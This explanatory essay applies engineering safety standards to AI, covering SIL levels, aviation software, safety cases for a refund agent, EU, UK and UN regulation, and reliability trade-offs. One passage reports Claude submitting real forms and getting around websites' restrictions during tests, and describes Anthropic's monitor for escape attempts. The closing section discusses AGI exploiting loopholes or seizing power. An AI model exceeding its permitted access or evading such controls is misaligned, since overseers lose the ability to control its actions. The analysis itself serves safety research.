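| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
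| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for systems that have to act at most about once a year, such as an emergency valve, and the right-hand column is for systems that act more often or all the time. Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the accident they want to prevent. For example, if the pressure in a chemical tank gets dangerously high once in ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion once in 20,000 years, the emergency valve may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 demands, which requires SIL 3.

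Aviation regulators require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from old accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 different failures that could be catastrophic, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

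### Software that nobody can test to the target

Engineers can often calculate whether hardware meets such a target. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for three computers running the same program, because a fault in the program affects all three. Testing the program for long enough to show that it meets the target would take hundreds of thousands of years.

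Regulators judge software largely by how its developers made it. In aviation they use DO-178C, which grades programs by the worst harm a failure could cause. Developers have to meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic, compared with 26 if it could have only minor effects. These objectives include tracing requirements to the code that implements them. For the most critical programs, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if reverse thrust requires that the wheels are on the ground and that the pilot has pulled a lever, one test has to change only whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only whether the lever is pulled.

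DO-178C doesn't convert any of this into a failure rate, and nobody has shown that meeting all 71 objectives gets a program to one failure in a billion hours. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach to software, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. (Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.)

Designers can also make a system depend less on its software. Aviation rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so designers add independent backups and analyse what could disable several of them at once. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on that analysis. Software that pushed the aircraft's nose down relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The software met its specification, but Boeing had rated this kind of failure as less than catastrophic, so it had not applied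 the strictest requirements.

Evidence about development is harder to get for a neural network, because no specific weights implement a given requirement. The EU's aviation safety agency has proposed *learning assurance*, under which developers provide evidence about the training data and about how the network performs on inputs it wasn't trained on. Developers can also put a small conventional program between the network and anything it could damage, such as a few lines of code that block unconfirmed payments.

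### Hazards without a malfunction

A car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera that meets its specification. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with such hazards under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor.

ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers deal with known hazardous situations by improving the product or keeping it out of them. They look for unknown ones in simulations and on test drives. They can stop when they have good evidence that the remaining risk from both kinds is acceptable. Nobody can count the unknown situations, so this evidence has to be indirect, such as how rarely testing still finds new ones.

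### A safety case for a refund agent

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires developers to write a safety case and get an independent assessment. It lists what the safety case has to address but doesn't set a failure rate or prescribe a design.

An online shop that gets 2,000 refund requests a day might want an AI agent to pay refunds without human approval. Its safety case would start with a *claim* that this version of the agent, handling requests in English, makes a wrong payment on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests and never pays more than $200.

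The *argument* divides the claim into parts that can each be supported by *evidence*. A few lines of ordinary code enforce the $200 limit whatever the AI does, and an engineer can prove that those lines are correct. The failure rate depends on the AI, so the evidence for it is a test on 3,000 recent requests, picked at random, which produced no wrong payments. By the rule of three, that is just enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

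An assessor then looks for *doubts*. The people who checked the test may have missed some wrong payments, and if they catch only 80%, the shop needs 3,750 clean tests instead of 3,000. Requests after Christmas may differ from those in the sample, so the shop should also test the agent on last January's requests or switch it off for the season. Fraudsters won't behave like a random sample of customers, so for them the safety case has to rely on firm limits, such as $200 per payment and one refund per order.

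If the shop can answer these doubts, the residual risk, leaving fraud aside, is an average of up to two wrong payments a day, costing at most $400. Its managers then have to decide whether to accept this risk.

The safety case also has to stay true after release. UL 4600 calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show if a claim is false. The shop could check 1,250 random requests a week. If 1 in 1,000 requests results in a wrong payment and the checkers catch 80% of these errors, they will find one a week on average. They would find four or more in only about 2% of weeks, so four in one week is a good reason to suspend the agent and investigate.

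People who already believe in a product can write a safety case that merely defends it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

### What the law requires

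Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as *high-risk* to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test each system against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but neither article gives a figure for what is acceptable or appropriate.

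Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. The articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Cars come under separate rules.

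The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires driverless cars in Britain to meet an "acceptably safe standard" and have an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The minister assesses each type of car for particular places and circumstances, so the same type could pass for motorways and fail for city centres. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction, or suspend it temporarily if one is suspected. These provisions had not come into force by June 2026.

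The British government proposed a more detailed standard in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) and called it unrealistic to expect zero collisions. Automated cars would have to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their behaviour would be judged against ten principles. The government decided against a numerical target. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and crash figures will arrive only after the minister has had to decide. A fair human benchmark is also hard to choose because crash rates vary between types of road. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

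A UN forum approved international rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that cars will have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley Austin calls the safety case the draft rules' "center of gravity" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft stated that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative limits. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release.

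GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would give manufacturers some freedom to decide what a competent driver is. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no single method would be presumed better. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with quite different imaginary drivers.

The version of the rules that governs vehicle approvals in Europe, Japan and many other countries will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives them six months from July 30, 2026 to do so. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for this version. The United States takes part through a separate agreement, and Sidley notes that the rules won't automatically change American law.

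### When 90% is enough

The required reliability depends on what a failure costs and who can catch it. An office worker who takes 20 minutes to write a letter might use an AI assistant that produces a usable draft 90% of the time. Reading the draft takes 5 minutes. If the worker catches four out of five bad drafts, 8% of letters need another 20 minutes of writing, and 2% go out with a mistake that takes, say, 30 minutes to sort out. The expected time per letter is

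$$5 + 0.08 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 30 = 7.2 \text{ minutes},$$

so the assistant saves almost 13 minutes a letter even though one draft in ten is bad.

An agent that pays suppliers' invoices with nobody checking might save $5 of staff time per invoice, while a wrong payment costs $2,000 on average. At 90% reliability, the expected loss from wrong payments is $200 per invoice. In general, if each task saves $b$ and each failure costs $c$, the agent is worth using only if its failure probability is below $b/c$. Here, that means fewer than 1 failure in 400 invoices, or reliability above 99.75%.

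This calculation treats one ruinous loss as equal to many small ones with the same total. It also ignores who bears the losses. A company may save money on every invoice while its suppliers pay for most of the mistakes. Where failures can kill people or bankrupt a company, a good average isn't enough, so safety standards set separate limits for the most serious failures.

### When the evidence falls short

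Suppose the invoice agent needs 99.75% reliability and has demonstrated only 90%. Its developer can improve it, but can also change how people use it.

The developer could make the agent's actions reversible. If the company holds each payment for a day and a check catches 95% of the wrong ones before they go out, the average cost of a wrong payment falls from $2,000 to $100. The agent then needs only 95% reliability to break even, not counting the cost of the check. It still falls short of that, but by much less than before.

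The agent could also abstain when it is unsure. Suppose it refers 30% of invoices to a clerk. If these include 99% of the invoices it would have got wrong, it makes a mistake on only about 1 in 700 of the rest, which is well within the limit. If they include only 90%, it makes a mistake on about 1 in 70, which is far too many. Abstaining therefore helps only if the agent's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it often was not.

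Narrowing the operating domain removes the conditions in which a product fails most. The document-reading product that failed far more often on handwriting would halve its failures by refusing handwritten pages. But a product can stay within its domain only if something can detect the boundary. A car permitted to drive only in dry weather needs to detect when it starts to rain and have a safe way to stop.

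A staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect before anyone finds it. Suppose a product gets a million requests a day and a new fault causes one failure per 100,000 requests. If the developer first sends 1% of requests to the new version, the fault causes one failure every ten days instead of ten a day. The developer then has to wait about a month for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so a short trial protects users only from common faults. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. This also limits how many people a fault can affect, but selected partners probably use a model differently from the general public.

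Monitoring lets a developer withdraw a product when its failures exceed what the safety case allows. Anthropic's tests of its own models show why a developer may need more than monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automatic monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

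When a model's actions are hard to reverse, removing its access is safer than monitoring how it uses that access. A monitor can miss an action such as sending a form, and nobody can unsend the form once someone has read it.

The suspension may make test results a poorer guide to how Claude behaves after release, because tests on an imitation of the web are less like real use. It also covers only evaluations, although some of the incidents happened in internal use.

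### Is it enough to beat the average driver?

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, considered three safety standards for driverless cars: safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful human driver, or as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

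The argument for allowing driverless cars once they are safer than the average driver is that more people would die if we waited for better ones. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars on American roads when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. This assumes that developers keep improving the cars and that early crashes don't turn the public against them.

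Critics reply that a good average can hide who gets hurt and how. Say human drivers kill 100 people in a city, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 50, including 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but walking would become more dangerous. Or ten of the 50 might be road workers killed in a closed lane that any sober driver would have avoided. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a driverless car should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. If a reasonable driver would have avoided a crash, they say, the company shouldn't be able to excuse it by pointing to the crashes its cars prevented.

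The British proposal is a compromise that uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, who is better than the average driver. One of the ten principles also forbids a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence thought this standard was still too low for a machine that never gets tired. The government answered that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that trying to meet one would delay the benefits.

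Waymo's record shows why the choice of standard matters. On city streets, its cars are much safer than the average driver. But the British principles would also require them to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and respond safely to emergency workers, and Waymo's recalls concern these situations. The weakness of judging behaviour is that the principles don't specify how often a car may misread a closure, which even careful drivers sometimes do.

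### Does high-reliability engineering suit very capable AI?

All these methods require someone to describe what the product should do. Researchers disagree about whether this will be possible for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that could do practically any intellectual job.

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. He counts himself among the people who worry that AI could cause human extinction, but he called that group's wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" such smart people had ever made. In 2022 he proposed writing hundreds of pages of specifications, with required behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

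Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what the device had to do and in what conditions, and they had detailed models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They ran tests mainly to compare the results with those models, because a mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked.

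Byrnes thinks this fails at the first step for AGI. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. Much of the AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AI must not do, because a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it followed to the letter. If developers could get it to follow the spirit of the rules, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. He still considers these engineering practices the bare minimum, because AGI will also have to work the first time, since no safe test can reproduce the conditions in which it could seize power. He expects that any useful specification would have to cover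 the AI's motivations, but he doesn't know how to write or test one.

Several readers disagreed. One suggested aiming for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks, as car engineers do without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Another reader pointed out that a data centre will run many copies of an AI, so engineers could build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Using many copies would help with random errors, but not with systematic mistakes, which copies of the same model share.

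Boaz Barak takes a position between the two in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Like Achiam, he wants AI to comply with detailed specifications. He thinks developers should reach as many nines of reliability as an application needs by putting more resources into safety, though he acknowledges that nobody knows how to do this yet. Where a specification has gaps, he wants the AI to do what ordinary people would consider reasonable, as a jury might.

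Barak uses aviation to show that very high reliability is possible but slow to achieve. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines of reliability. But deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, which is 25 years per nine. At that pace, an AI product with three nines would need a century to reach seven. Barak doesn't think AI developers have 50 years. He adds that airlines can count safe landings, whereas a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

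Barak and Byrnes disagree mainly about what future AI will be like. Barak expects it to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, which would let developers test safety methods on today's models and keep the methods that work. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that keeps learning as it works, so tests on current models would be a poor guide to its behavior. Even if Barak is right, Byrnes's objection about unfamiliar conditions still applies, because developers can't yet predict how a model that follows its rules in tests will behave in situations the tests didn't cover.
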